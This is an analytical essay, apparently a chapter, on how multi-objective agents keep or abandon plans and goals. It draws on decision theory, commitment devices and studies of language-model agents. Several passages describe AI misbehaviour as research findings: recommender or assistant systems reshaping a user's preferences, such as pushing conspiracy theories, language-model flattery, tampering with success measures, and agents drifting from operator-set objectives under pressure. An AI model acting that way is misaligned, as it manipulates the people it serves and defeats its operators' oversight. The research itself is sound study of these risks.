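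*The alignment stability problem*, an article on keeping AI systems aligned as they learn, suggests that a system with several goals might reduce them to one through reflection and self-modification. It adds that people don't do this, but that their intelligence and ability to modify themselves are limited. This is a conjecture, and the traveller's case gives a reason to doubt it holds in general. An agent that judges changes by a fixed sum has no reason to drop a goal just because it conflicts with another. Reduction to a single goal is more likely if one component can gain control of self-modification.

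### How new objectives arise

An agent can't protect its objectives from changes that it doesn't notice. One such change happens when a means becomes an end. John Stuart Mill's example was money, which people first want for what it buys and may come to want for itself. If a person saving for a long journey keeps saving after the journey becomes impossible, with no other use for the money in mind, then saving has become an objective of its own.

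Shard theory, which Alex Turner and Quintin Pope proposed in 2022, describes how training might produce such objectives. A reward strengthens whatever processes in the learner led to it, in situations like the one where it was received. The learner ends up with many motives, called "shards", each active only in certain contexts. For example, a robot rewarded for tidying kitchens and for chatting in sitting rooms might acquire one motive for each room, and neither motive need aim at reward itself. If the robot plans its day in the sitting room, it may abandon the plan when it enters the kitchen. Control then passes from one component to another, as it does when an immediate reward appears and an impatient component takes over.

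Shard theory is a hypothesis about how learning systems form values, and critics dispute it. According to *The alignment stability problem*, Turner argues that dominant shards will resist change by preventing other shards from forming stronger links to reward. The article describes this as a strong case against sudden shifts, but says it doesn't explain slow drift or the balance between several goals. It also says that a system that continues to learn may keep the same goal but revise its understanding of what that goal means. A system trained to produce diamonds, for example, might end up with a different idea of what a diamond is.

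Reflection may also change an agent's priorities. Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, picture an agent's plans as a stack, with its broadest aims at the top and its next steps at the bottom. On a long task, the agent needs to know when to give up on a step that isn't working. They propose that it should reconsider if rebuilding the stack from some level, using everything it now knows, would change its immediate priority.

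This rule makes an agent good at revising plans, but it also applies to the agent's highest-level goals. Suppose the agent has an aim that its designers intended but that it would drop on examination. The more closely the agent follows the rule, the sooner it will examine and drop that aim. Lucassen and colleagues present this as a way future systems might fail. To find out whether the two conditions for this failure exist, they tested several of OpenAI's language models, all of which OpenAI has since replaced with far more capable ones.

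In one test, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 started solving quadratic equations by factoring and switched to the quadratic formula if necessary. The researchers interrupted each solution at intervals and asked the model whether to change its approach. GPT-4 became more likely to say yes just before it actually switched, as the rule predicts, and GPT-3.5-turbo did not. But the answers varied considerably with the wording of the question, and the researchers had to choose one wording arbitrarily. They also intended to use only equations that can't be factored, but two of their printed examples can be, so switching in those cases was not a response to a failed strategy.

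Another test measured how well four models updated their plans. Each model repeatedly chose among three levers with average payouts of 50, 100 and 150. GPT-3.5-turbo did worst, but no GPT-4 model was consistently the best, and none reliably settled on the most profitable lever.

The test that came closest to having a model revise its preferences used the card game Dominion. The researchers drew six cards at a time and asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 which card in each pair they preferred. When the answers formed a cycle like Jay's, the researchers asked the model whether to remove it. GPT-4 had far fewer cycles and chose to remove every one it was shown, under all six wordings of the question. GPT-3.5-turbo chose to keep some.

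Lucassen and colleagues conclude that preference instability increases with capability. This is true only in the sense that GPT-4 changed its preferences more readily on reflection, since they contained fewer inconsistencies to begin with. Moreover, preferring one card to another is a judgement about how to win. A model that removes a cycle from its preferences has corrected a mistake about the means, and still aims to win. The test does not show whether a model would also drop one of its highest aims on reflection.

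### Inconsistency as a safeguard

The chess agent could also raise its score without changing its utility function, by tampering with the program that reports the state of the game. Everitt and colleagues' theorem doesn't rule this out. *Irrationality as a defense mechanism for reward hacking*, a 2026 proposal, suggests that inconsistency may be part of what stops agents from falsifying their own measures of success.

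In its example, Alice wants to be successful but can only go by her own sense of success. To protect it, she avoids a prestigious university that might reject her and applies to a worse one that is sure to accept her. But she also wants her friend to see her as successful, and guilt about looking like a loser may push her to apply to the better university. In the proposed model, Alice picks one of these motives at random for each action, with odds that depend on how strongly she identifies with each. Together, the two motives make her more successful, even though both are about how successful she seems, to herself or to her friend.

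The article presents this as an idea that still needs a formal or empirical test. One commenter objected that people often deceive themselves, and that when they don't, it is because they care about the real thing. The reply was that self-deception is the default, and the puzzle is why people don't take it to the point of death.

However, Alice benefits from having a second motive rather than from switching between the two, so she doesn't need to be inconsistent. Suppose the safe application scores 5 for her own sense of success and 1 for her friend's opinion, and the ambitious one scores 3 and 6. If she always adds the two scores with equal weights, the ambitious application wins by 9 to 6, and she makes it every time. If she instead picks one motive at random with even odds, she makes it only half the time.

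Switching at random between objectives does help if Alice can inflate one of the measures without limit. A score of 1,000 for her own sense of success would dominate the sum, but with random switching she would still base half her actions on her friend's opinion. A cap on each score would also limit the damage, and it would let her keep to her plans.

### Which preferences should judge a plan

If an agent expects its preferences to change, it has to decide which of them should count. Suppose a young Russian will inherit land, and his ideals will fade whatever he does. In his youth he can campaign for land reform or learn to manage an estate. When he inherits, he can give away all the land, half of it or none.

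When he is young, he values campaigning at 5 and learning estate management at 0, and he values giving away all the land at 10, half at 7 and none at 0. Later, he values campaigning at 0 and learning estate management at 4, and he values giving away all the land at 0, half still at 7 and none at 10.

| Plan | By his young preferences | By his later preferences | Each stage by his preferences at the time | Average of young and later |
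|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign, give away all | 15 | 0 | 5 | 7.5 |
| Campaign, give away half | 12 | 7 | 12 | 9.5 |
| Campaign, keep all | 5 | 10 | 15 | 7.5 |
| Learn, give away all | 10 | 4 | 0 | 7 |
| Learn, give away half | 7 | 11 | 7 | 9 |
| Learn, keep all | 0 | 14 | 10 | 7 |

The best plan is different under each of the four standards. Under the preferences he has when young, it is to campaign and give away all the land, which is the plan he tries to enforce through his wife. Under his later preferences, it is to learn estate management and keep all the land. If each stage is judged by his preferences at that stage, he should campaign and then keep the land. Under the average, he should campaign and give away half.

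A review of Parfit's later book *Reasons and Persons* in The New York Review of Books contrasts two theories of rational action. Under the self-interest theory, a person should make his life as a whole go as well as possible, while under the present-aim theory he should do whatever best achieves his current aims. The self-interest theory doesn't settle the Russian's case, because each of the four standards is a plausible measure of how well his life goes.

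If he follows his current aims at each stage and doesn't bind himself, he will campaign and then keep the land. This is inconsistent, because in his youth he planned to give everything away. A man who judges each stage by the preferences he has during that stage will do the same things without being inconsistent, because he intended to keep the land all along.

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, argues that an agent should use its present beliefs about what will happen, but judge the outcomes by a weighted average of its past, present and future utilities. He wrote the book after trying for a long time to decide whether to adopt a child. He argues that in such cases he should treat himself as a collective of selves with different values, rather than as a single person.

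As with Harsanyi's weighted sum, the Russian has to choose a common scale and the weights. In the example, giving away half the land is best if the preferences of his youth have between 30 and 70 per cent of the weight. If each self gives its own preferences 80 per cent, he plans in his youth to give everything away and later decides to keep it all. So the average keeps him consistent only if his selves roughly agree about the weights. Weights based on Parfit's connections of memory and character would probably shift over time, because he is most closely connected to the self that is choosing.

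Judging by final preferences has a different weakness. In a paper on nudges (small interventions that steer people's choices), Pettigrew discusses the proposal that a nudge is legitimate if the person approves of it afterwards. He considers L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein's objection that the person may approve only because the nudge changed their values.

### When the plan changes the preferences

This objection matters most when whoever makes the plan can influence the preferences used to judge it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies an AI system in that position. It extends the usual model of reinforcement learning, in which a single reward function scores every action, by making the score also depend on θ, the cognitive state of the person the system serves. The same event can therefore score differently depending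 on which θ is used to evaluate it, and an action can change both θ and the state of the world.

In one of their examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob initially dislikes them, so showing him one scores −100, but it also turns him into a conspiracy theorist. While he is one, each theory he is shown scores 100. Showing him nothing scores 0 and returns him to his original state. Under each standard, showing him a conspiracy theory every day for three days compares with showing him none as follows:

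| Standard | A conspiracy theory every day | None |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's initial preferences | −300 | 0 |
| Bob's preferences on each day | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 0 |
| Bob's final preferences | 300 | 0 if he stays as he was |

Bob's initial preferences are his only protection, and they protect him only because he was not yet a conspiracy theorist when the system began interacting with him. If he had been, the same standard would require the system to keep him one, even if he later stopped believing the theories by chance.

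Serving a person's initial preferences can also lead a system to change that person. Carroll and colleagues adapt another case from Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would never try without encouragement. An assistant that serves his initial preferences encourages him. He becomes a poet and comes to hate the life, and every further step scores −10 by his new preferences. The assistant continues to encourage him because it still counts only his initial preferences.

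Carroll and colleagues find versions of these standards in existing systems. A recommender system that learns to maximise clicks over time scores each moment by the user's preferences at that moment. Training a language model on people's ratings of finished answers resembles the final standard, because the answer may already have influenced the person who rates it. They suggest this helps explain why language models flatter users. A system that learns a person's preferences once and then optimises them for a long time follows the initial standard.

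Planning less far ahead doesn't reliably solve the problem. Changing Bob's preferences produces a net gain only over three days or more, when each day is scored by the preferences he has that day. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a simple class of cases with one irreversible change of preferences. If the average score after the change can be higher than the best average without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always bring about the change. But a short-sighted system may choose clickbait, because it ignores the trust it will lose later.

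They also consider judging by the preferences a person would have had without the system. This allows for natural growth, but it does not help Derek, whose ambition would have remained if nobody had encouraged him. A stricter version forbids the system from changing how those preferences develop at all, which in most of their examples leaves it with nothing useful to do. A designer could instead declare one set of preferences correct, but would then have to defend that choice. Pitis's historical discounting lies between judging by initial preferences and judging by current ones, since it lets the influence of early preferences fade.

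Their most cautious proposal requires a plan to be at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences the person could come to have. Among the plans that pass, the system picks one that no other passing plan Pareto-dominates. If nobody interferes with the young Russian, he will campaign and then keep the land, which scores 5 by his young preferences and 10 by his later ones. The only one of the other five plans in the table that does at least as well on both is to learn estate management and give away half the land, which scores 7 and 11. None of the other standards chose this plan. In Bob's case, the only plan that passes is to show him nothing.

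## Binding a later choice or keeping to a plan

An agent may abandon a plan later, whichever preferences it used to choose the plan. Suppose that on Monday an agent expects a choice between 6 units on Tuesday and 10 on Wednesday, and that it values any delayed payment at half its amount. On Monday the two payments are worth 3 and 5 to it, so it plans to wait for the 10. On Tuesday they are worth 6 and 5, so it now prefers the 6. Which payment it ends up with depends on whether it foresees this reversal and what it can do about it.

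| Kind of agent | What it expects on Monday | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | It will wait | Takes the 6 |
| Sophisticated, with no way to bind itself | It will take the 6 | Takes the 6 |
| Sophisticated, with a way to bind itself | It will take the 6 unless it prevents this | Pays for a commitment and gets the 10 |
| Resolute | It will wait | Gets the 10 without paying |

A naive agent assumes that on Tuesday it will rank the payments as it does on Monday. A sophisticated agent predicts its later choices correctly and follows Strotz's advice to choose only among plans it will carry out. If it can't restrict Tuesday's choice, it plans to take the 6. It then keeps to its plan, but gets the payment it wanted less on Monday.

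A commitment is an act that removes a later option or makes it less rewarding. The sophisticated agent would give up as many as 2 units on Monday to remove the 6-unit option, because doing so would raise that day's value of its prospects from 3 to 5. Alternatively, it would give up as many as 4 of Wednesday's 10 units, because on Monday those count at half value. The naive agent would give up nothing, since it expects to wait anyway.

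Foresight can leave an agent worse off if it cannot commit to a plan. Suppose the agent could also wait until Thursday for 18 units. On Tuesday the naive agent values the three payments at 6, 5 and 9, so it waits for the 18. On Wednesday it values the 10 at 10 and the 18 at 9, so it takes the 10. The sophisticated agent knows on Tuesday that if it waits, it will take the 10 on Wednesday. It values that at only 5 on Tuesday, so it takes the 6. By Monday's preferences, the naive agent's 10 units are better than the sophisticated agent's 6.

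### Commitment devices

The best-known commitment is that of Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Most commitment devices leave the option open but attach a penalty to it. In the example, a fine of just over 1 unit, due immediately, is enough to stop the agent from taking the 6 on Tuesday. If the fine is due later, it has to be just over 2. In both cases the agent waits, so it never has to pay the fine.

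A notice period can work without any penalty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a pension scheme that deducts part of each member's pay and requires a month's notice to leave. If our agent had to request the 6 units a day ahead, it would decide on Monday, when it prefers the 10. It would keep both options and give up only the ability to choose at the last moment.

Like people, pigeons can bind their later choices. In a 1974 experiment by the psychiatrist George Ainslie, pigeons more often chose a larger, later reward well in advance if doing so kept them from being offered the smaller, sooner one shortly before it was available.

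A penalty can leave an agent worse off if the agent underestimates its own bias. Suppose an agent will choose on Tuesday between receiving 6 that day and 10 later. On Monday it believes that on Tuesday it will count later payments at 0.55 of their value, when the true figure is 0.5. It expects to value the 10 at 5.5, so a fine of 0.75 for taking the 6 looks sufficient. On Tuesday the 6 less the fine is worth 5.25 and the 10 only 5, so the agent takes the 6 and pays the fine. Without the penalty, it would have received the full 6.

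In practice, committing to save can increase people's savings or lose them money. Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin offered clients of a Philippine bank an account that blocked withdrawals until the client had reached a savings goal. Of the clients offered the account, 28 per cent opened one. After a year, bank savings among everyone offered the account, including those who didn't open one, had increased by about 80 per cent relative to a control group. In a later Philippine experiment by Anett John, 55 per cent of the people who took up a commitment to save defaulted and lost money.

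### Temptation that an agent resists

A commitment may be worth paying for even if the agent would have chosen well without it. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, model an agent that ranks menus before it has to choose from them. Each option x has a value u(x), which is what it is worth when it is the only option, and a temptation value v(x). The value of a menu A is

U(A) = (the highest u(x) + v(x) in A) − (the highest v(y) in A)

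The agent picks the option with the highest u + v, where u is the option's value without temptation and v is how much it tempts the agent. The agent then loses the cost of self-control, which is the highest v on the menu minus the v of the option it picked. Suppose a salad has a value of 5 and doesn't tempt the agent, while a cake has a value of 2 and tempts it by 2. The agent picks the salad, because its total is 5 and the cake's is 4, but loses 2 by resisting the cake.

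| Menu | Choice | Value of the menu |
|---|---|---|
| Salad | Salad | 5 + 0 − 0 = 5 |
| Salad and cake | Salad | 5 + 0 − 2 = 3 |
| Cake | Cake | 2 + 2 − 2 = 2 |

The agent chooses salad from either of the first two menus, but would give up as much as 2 units to keep the cake off the menu. If the cake's temptation value were 4, the agent would choose the cake, the menu would be worth 2 + 4 − 4 = 2, and removing the cake would be worth 3.

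Gul and Pesendorfer prove that this formula represents any ranking of menus that satisfies four axioms. Three are versions of the standard axioms of completeness with transitivity, continuity and independence. The fourth, "set betweenness", requires that if menu A is at least as good as menu B, the combined menu is no better than A and no worse than B. An ordinary agent judges a menu by its best option, so adding a worse menu to a better one doesn't change its value. Set betweenness is weaker because it also allows the addition to lower the value.

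But the axiom also limits the harm that adding temptations can do. In the formula only the strongest temptation counts, so adding a biscuit that tempts the agent less than the cake has no effect. Gul and Pesendorfer acknowledge that temptations might instead accumulate. If resisting cake and biscuits together is harder than resisting either one, a menu of salad, cake and biscuits could be worse than both a menu of salad and cake and a menu of salad and biscuits, which the axiom rules out.

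Strotz's agent pays for a commitment only to remove an option that it would otherwise take. Schelling's traveller, who pays extra for a room with the television disconnected, may do so because she would otherwise watch it, or because she would resist but wants to avoid the struggle. An observer would have to see what she does when the set is working to know which. If she goes to bed, she paid to avoid the struggle, and Strotz's model can't explain why she paid.

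When self-control is too hard, the agent always gives in, and the two models predict the same behaviour, but they differ on whether commitment makes the agent better off. In Strotz's model, ruling out the 6 gains 2 units by Monday's values but loses 1 by Tuesday's, so one self benefits and the other is worse off. Gul and Pesendorfer's agent, much like the agent in the dual-self model, has the same preferences on both dates, so removing a temptation clearly benefits it.

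This conclusion depends on the assumption that satisfying a temptation has no value of its own. The formula subtracts the frustration of leaving the cake but adds nothing for the pleasure of eating it beyond what u already includes. If eating cake were one of the agent's objectives, with v as its utility function, an ordinary sum would score the salad at 5 and the cake at 4, and the agent would have no reason to prefer a shorter menu. A designer therefore has to decide which motives of an agent with several objectives are objectives and which are only temptations before concluding that a commitment helps the agent.

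### One choice as a precedent

Ainslie proposed a form of self-control that needs no outside device. The agent treats each choice as a precedent for later ones, so that more seems to be at stake than the reward in front of it. His theory starts from hyperbolic discounting, which is steepest over the first days of delay. With the standard formula, the value of a reward is

amount / (1 + delay in days)

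An agent values 6 units now at 6 and 10 units tomorrow at 5, so it takes the 6 units if it considers the choice in isolation. Suppose it faces the same choice four times, two days apart, and decides on all four together.

| | First choice | Second | Third | Fourth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 units at once each time | 6.00 | 2.00 | 1.20 | 0.86 | 10.06 |
| 10 units a day later each time | 5.00 | 2.50 | 1.67 | 1.25 | 10.42 |

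The larger rewards are worth more on every occasion except the first, and with four choices these gains outweigh the initial loss. With only three choices, the smaller rewards would still be worth more in total, at 9.20 against 9.17. An agent that counts everything later at half value needs a bundle of only two, worth 9 if it takes the smaller rewards and 10 if it waits. With a constant discount factor, each later pair would be a scaled-down copy of the first, so bundling would not change the choice. *Choice Bundling Increases Valuation of Delayed Losses More Than Gains*, a study of cigarette smokers, therefore treats the effect as a prediction unique to hyperbolic discounting.

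However, the agent can't make the later choices today. Ainslie's *Recursive Self-Prediction* describes the link between present and later choices as a bargaining game like a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players both do better if they cooperate but each gains by cheating. The players are the person's successive selves, and each present choice is a test case for whether they will cooperate. Someone who would rather stay in bed than jog in the rain may get up because staying in would be evidence that she isn't the kind of person who jogs, and she would then expect less of herself tomorrow.

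In the table, waiting loses 1 unit of value on the first choice and would gain a total of 1.36 on the other three. Waiting on the first choice is therefore worthwhile only if it raises the probability of waiting on each later occasion by about 74 percentage points. With ten choices in the series, 35 points would be enough. For waiting to be worthwhile, a person must either believe that one lapse will make later lapses much more likely or expect many similar choices.

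There is good evidence that bundling makes people more patient when one decision fixes the whole series. Stein and Madden (2021), in *Choice bundling, unpacked*, asked 252 adults online to choose between $500 now and $1,000 later, and adjusted the delay until participants valued the two about equally. They then divided both sums into three or nine instalments. Among participants who passed the attention checks, the average acceptable delay was 266 days for single payments, 443 for three instalments and 715 for nine. The hyperbolic formula predicted these increases fairly well. But the money was hypothetical, and participants could not take the smaller reward today and plan to wait next time.

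In two earlier experiments, researchers told some participants that their first choice would usually predict their later ones, but left them free to choose differently. The systematic review *Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting* reports that these participants discounted less, and that those whose first choice fixed the rest discounted less still. The suggestion comes closer to Ainslie's mechanism than fixing the later choices does. Stein and Madden note that in one of the two experiments, the suggestion had a clear effect for food but not for money.

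*Do People Bundle Sequences of Choices?* (Ainslie, Harrison and colleagues, 2018) criticises both experiments. In one, the researchers promised to come back for later choices and never did. They also told participants the hypothesis they were testing, which could have prompted the answers the researchers wanted. In the other, participants' answers affected which amounts they saw next, and this could have given them an incentive to misreport.

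Ainslie and colleagues ran an experiment with 230 students and real money. Some students chose between an amount at an early date and a larger one 28 days later. Others saw two or three such choices side by side, 35 days apart. Some of this second group had to make the same choice throughout, while the rest could choose separately but gave almost identical answers for each date. In the statistical model, constant discounting was the better description of 74 per cent of choices in the bundled sessions and 30 per cent in the others.

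The students became more consistent but not clearly more patient, since their estimated discount rates did not fall. A student who clicked the same side in every column to save effort would have looked just as consistent. Because the students made all their choices in one session, none of them had to pass up a smaller reward five weeks later to preserve a precedent set on the first day, which is the situation Ainslie's theory is about.

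The theory's main difficulty is that the agent can do better still by making an exception. If it takes the 6 units just this once and the larger rewards on the other three occasions, the total is 11.42, better than either row of the table. To justify the exception, it needs only a reason why today's choice sets no precedent. Ainslie and colleagues list familiar reasons, such as New Year's Eve or being on holiday. They also describe Schelling's smoker, who agrees to pay fines to friends who catch her smoking, then arranges solitary trips out of town. Schelling suggests that people who succeed in quitting have usually failed several times first and learned which loopholes to close.

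The next choice offers the same 11.42, so an agent that accepts one poor excuse has reason to expect to accept another. A rule without exceptions is therefore easier to keep, but it also rules out justified exceptions.

### Whether it is rational to keep to a plan

The resolute agent still prefers the 6 on Tuesday, but it waits because that was the plan, without relying on a commitment device or a precedent. Edward McClennen and David Gauthier defend such choices by assessing ways of deliberating instead of single actions. An agent that always follows its current preferences either gets the 6 or gives something up to bind itself, while one that keeps to plans it did well to adopt gets the 10 without giving anything up. If the second way of deliberating serves the agent's concerns better, they argue, it is rational to act on it even when it requires the less preferred action.

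In Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, a billionaire offers someone a million dollars if, at midnight, she intends to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin would make her ill for a day but do no lasting harm. If she forms the intention, she receives the money before it is time to drink and keeps it whether or not she drinks. She may not use hypnosis or bets to strengthen her intention. By the afternoon, drinking can only make her ill. But if she knows at midnight that she will reason this way, she can't sincerely intend to drink, so she gets no money.

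Suppose the money is worth 100 to her and a day of illness costs 1. Someone who reliably carries out her intentions ends up with 99, and someone who always follows her current preferences ends up with 0. Gauthier and McClennen conclude that drinking is rational. Many philosophers find this conclusion absurd and take it as evidence against the view. Waiting for the 10 units is easier to defend because waiting itself brings the agent the larger payment, whereas the toxin drinker's benefit comes entirely from her earlier intention to drink.

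Michael Bratman's defence of plans doesn't imply as directly that one should drink the toxin. He holds that there is some rational pressure to keep to a plan as long as nothing is wrong with it, and that a planner should consider how she will see the matter at the end, or at suitable stages along the way. The pressure to keep to a plan would stop Abraham from turning back at the foot of the mountain, because he has no preference against his plan. Considering later regret, our agent should wait, since on Thursday it would otherwise wish it had the 10 instead of the 6. Someone who pours the toxin away will have the money and her health, so she will have nothing to regret.

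But regret depends on when the agent looks back. On Tuesday evening, an agent that has waited still values the 10 at only 5, and may wish it had taken the 6. Bratman's condition also doesn't support the young Russian's plan, because he won't regret keeping his land once his ideals have faded. The condition favours the preferences that come last, so it works for a passing temptation but not for a lasting change in what the agent wants.

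In later work, Bratman suggests that when rationality requires someone to keep to a plan, it may also put pressure on her to change her current preferences. If she changes them, she no longer acts against her preferences by keeping to the plan. An agent with Pitis's changing weights doesn't act against its preferences either. Gustafsson's objection that only reachable options should matter applies to both kinds of agent if their past choices affect how they rank the same future.

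Robert Nozick proposed another way to change what a choice is worth: the agent can count an action's value as a symbol of something larger. The self-torturer might see the next setting as a symbol of all the settings up to excruciating pain, and stop. Unlike Ainslie's jogger, he doesn't need to believe that his present choice will affect or predict later ones. But the proposal doesn't determine which action should carry this meaning, so he could just as well attach it to the setting after next.

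Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman doubt that plans are central. They consider someone who surfs the web during a break from writing an important memo. One more second of surfing never makes the difference between finishing the memo and failing to, so at each moment surfing seems better, but if she goes on long enough she will fail. On their view, she needs permission to do something other than what is best at that moment, for the sake of a reasonable project, and she has to use it often enough, but she doesn't need to set a stopping time and resolutely keep to it.

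A permission to stop suits projects with vague goals better than a plan does, because any exact stopping time would be arbitrary. But someone who is surfing instead of working can use the permission at any second, and she makes no identifiable mistake by waiting one second more. An artificial agent would need some rule for using its permissions, such as going back to work with a probability of 1 per cent each second. It would then surf for about 100 seconds on average, with about a 1 in 400 chance of still surfing after ten minutes. The agent would not have to plan a stopping time, but it would have to obey the random draw when it came.

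The permission view is also less informative about the choice between 6 and 10 units, where the agent makes a single decision with a definite result. The agent may wait if the 10 units belong to a larger project, such as saving for retirement, but one failure to wait need not ruin it.

### Whichever component has control does the binding

Philosophers usually write about a person who binds herself. In an agent with several components, the component in control on Monday binds the one in control on Tuesday, and it may not act for the agent as a whole. If the digger had control first, it could dig its hole and throw the spade into a river, leaving the hole open on every later day without further work. If the filler had control first, it could throw the spade away while the ground was still level. Either commitment ends the cycle of digging and filling, but the outcome depends only on which component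 acted first.

This gives competing components a reason to commit the agent before the other does. Suppose two components take turns in control until Friday, when the agent will choose the option with the highest total score. Option A scores 10 for the first component and 0 for the second, and option B scores the reverse. There is a three-quarters chance that a compromise scoring 8 for each will be available, and the agent will learn on Thursday whether it is. If it isn't, the agent will toss a coin between A and B.

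If neither component binds the agent, each expects ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 5 = 7.25. But the component in control on Monday will commit the agent to its own option, because that gets it 10 for certain. If chance decides which component has control on Monday, each expects only 5 before the draw. Both would prefer a rule that prevents commitments before Thursday. Without such a rule, a component that expects its rival to have control on Monday has a reason to commit the agent on Sunday, even longer before the arrival of information that would have helped them both.

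A commitment can also be harmful when there is no rival, because it blocks warranted revisions as well as unwarranted ones. In the example of 6 and 10 units, suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that the agent will learn on Tuesday that the later payment will not be made. On Monday, a commitment to wait is then worth 0.7 × 5 = 3.5, compared with 3 for taking the 6, so the agent gains only 0.5 from the commitment instead of 2. If the chance is above 40 per cent, the agent does better without the commitment.

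A commitment that applies only while the later payment is still available would be worth 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 3 = 4.4. But someone has to judge on Tuesday whether the payment has fallen through. If the component that favors the 6 makes that judgment, it has an incentive to conclude that the payment is gone, just as a smoker trying to quit has an incentive to decide that smoking on holiday doesn't count.

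### Agreements among components

Sophisticated choice doesn't require agreement among the components, because a component only has to predict what the others will do when they gain control. An outside commitment doesn't require agreement either, if the component in control has the means to bind its successors.

To carry out a resolute choice, an agent with a single decision-maker needs only to remember its plan and act on it. If control passes between components, every component that gains control before the plan is complete has to follow it. Bundling similarly requires each component to expect its successors to cooperate, because it has no reason to set a good precedent that they will ignore. An agent with history-dependent weights, including the version with N-step commitment, keeps to its plan only if no component resets the weights early. A contract between vetoing components fails if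 the loser can take back its veto.

The components can enforce an agreement themselves if they will keep interacting. Suppose cooperation gives each of them 3 units a day. A component that breaks the agreement gets 5 that day, but the other then stops cooperating, and each gets 1 a day from then on. With a discount factor of 0.9, keeping the agreement is worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30 and breaking it is worth 5 + 9 = 14. With a factor of 0.4, keeping it is worth 5 and breaking it is worth 5.67. The threat of lost cooperation therefore fails to restrain impatient components, which often need restraint most. It also fails if a component is about to lose control for good, like the oldest of Strotz's brothers, or can remove its rival before the rival retaliates.

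A deposit can replace the threat. In the pizza contract, David would gain an average of 0.25 per pizza by taking back the veto he lost in the lottery. With a discount factor of 0.9 per pizza, this gain totals 2.5, so he would keep the agreement if breaking it meant losing a deposit worth more than 2.5 to him. However, someone other than David has to hold the deposit, and a component that gains full control of the agent could recover it.

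The most reliable enforcer of a plan is one that the agent's components can't control. Odysseus's crew had wax in their ears, so the Sirens couldn't tempt them, and they had orders to ignore him if he asked for release. For an artificial agent, the operator or a separate program could refuse to let any one component change the plan, the weights or the rules for control.

The enforcer could still accept a change that every party to the agreement approves. In the late-payment example, the component that wanted to wait would agree to take the 6 once the 10 had fallen through. But Bob couldn't undo the bet on the cake after seeing that it was red, because Alice would refuse. Joint consent allows revisions that benefit everyone and blocks those that favour only the component now in control. However, if a revision would bring one component 10 units and leave another no worse off, the second can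 still hold out until the first gives it a share.

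## What has been measured in language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program that repeatedly gives a language model a record of the task so far and has it choose the next action, such as buying shares or editing a file. The operator usually states the objective in a system prompt, an instruction at the start of the record. Researchers who test whether agents stick to their objectives mostly measure goal drift, a growing departure from the objective in the system prompt. An agent can drift without being dynamically inconsistent, because it may never have ranked its options as the prompt requires.

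### What a test has to show

Suppose an agent has been instructed to keep a portfolio's emissions low. It buys shares in a solar company for ten quarters, then receives a letter from a pension fund that needs higher returns, and buys shares in an oil company. The agent may have lost track of the instruction, which is now many pages back, or it may have taken "low" to leave some room for profit. It may be copying an earlier purchase of oil shares from the record, or it may have bought the oil shares by mistake. It may also have been ready from the start to make an exception for a pension fund in difficulty, in which case it is following its policy.

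The purchase is dynamically inconsistent only if the agent would have rejected it in advance for this situation. To test this, an experimenter has to show the agent the letter at the start, ask what it should do if the letter arrives after ten quarters, and compare the answer with what it later does. Repeating the question and the decision several times would show how much of the difference is random. The experimenter also has to check that the agent can still state its objective, that the prompt clearly covers the case, and that the agent makes the right trade when its record contains nothing to copy.

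In the three main studies of goal drift, the agent is not asked for its own ranking in advance, so the studies can't show that it reversed that ranking. They can rule out some of the other explanations for the drift.

### Drift under pressure

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models from 2024 in charge of a simulated investment fund. Each model's prompt set one objective, either maximising profit or minimising emissions, and the two required different investments. Each step represented one quarter. News reports and messages from investors and staff favoured the other objective, but never directly told the model to change. If the model drifted towards that objective, further news praised the new strategy.

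The drift score compares a run without pressure to a run with it. If the agent puts 80 per cent of its available money into the right shares in the first run and 60 per cent in the second, the score is 0.2. Arike and colleagues scored any increase under pressure as 0, so random variation alone produces a small positive average. For example, if chance lowered the percentage by 10 points in half the comparisons and raised it by 10 points in the other half, the average score would be 0.05.

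The measured scores were much larger than that. With a prompt that simply stated the objective, they ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the objective was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. Ambiguity in the prompt is a better explanation for the drift than lack of skill, because with profit as the objective, the two more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted most. A fund manager given this prompt could reasonably think that investors' wishes mattered too. When the prompt instead called the objective the agent's only goal and told it to ignore the other completely, the drift almost disappeared.

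In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with models from 2025 and an even more explicit prompt. GPT-5.1, GPT-5 mini, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no drift apart from minor fluctuations during 30 quarters of pressure against the profit objective. GPT-4o mini, from 2024, did drift under the same prompt, so the prompt alone doesn't explain the improvement.

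Long tasks can also go wrong without any pressure. In *Vending-Bench*, agents manage a simulated vending-machine business in runs that can exceed 20 million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). According to the survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026), capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model sometimes fell into a loop and rarely recovered. These failures had no clear link to how much of its context window (the text it can read at once) the model had filled, so running out of memory is an unlikely cause. Getting stuck in a loop is also not a change in how the agent ranks its objectives.

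The same survey describes another way drift can occur. When a system shortens its record to save space, it may leave out part of the objective, and the agent then no longer has access to that part. An experimenter can test for this by restoring the missing instruction.

### Copying the record

Arike and colleagues also instructed their agents to seek profit until the fund reached a target, and then to return to reducing emissions. The agents had to notice for themselves when the fund reached the target. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no drift in its purchases in any of 240 runs, even after as many as 64 quarters of seeking profit. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. The models were generally worse at selling the old shares than at buying the right new ones.

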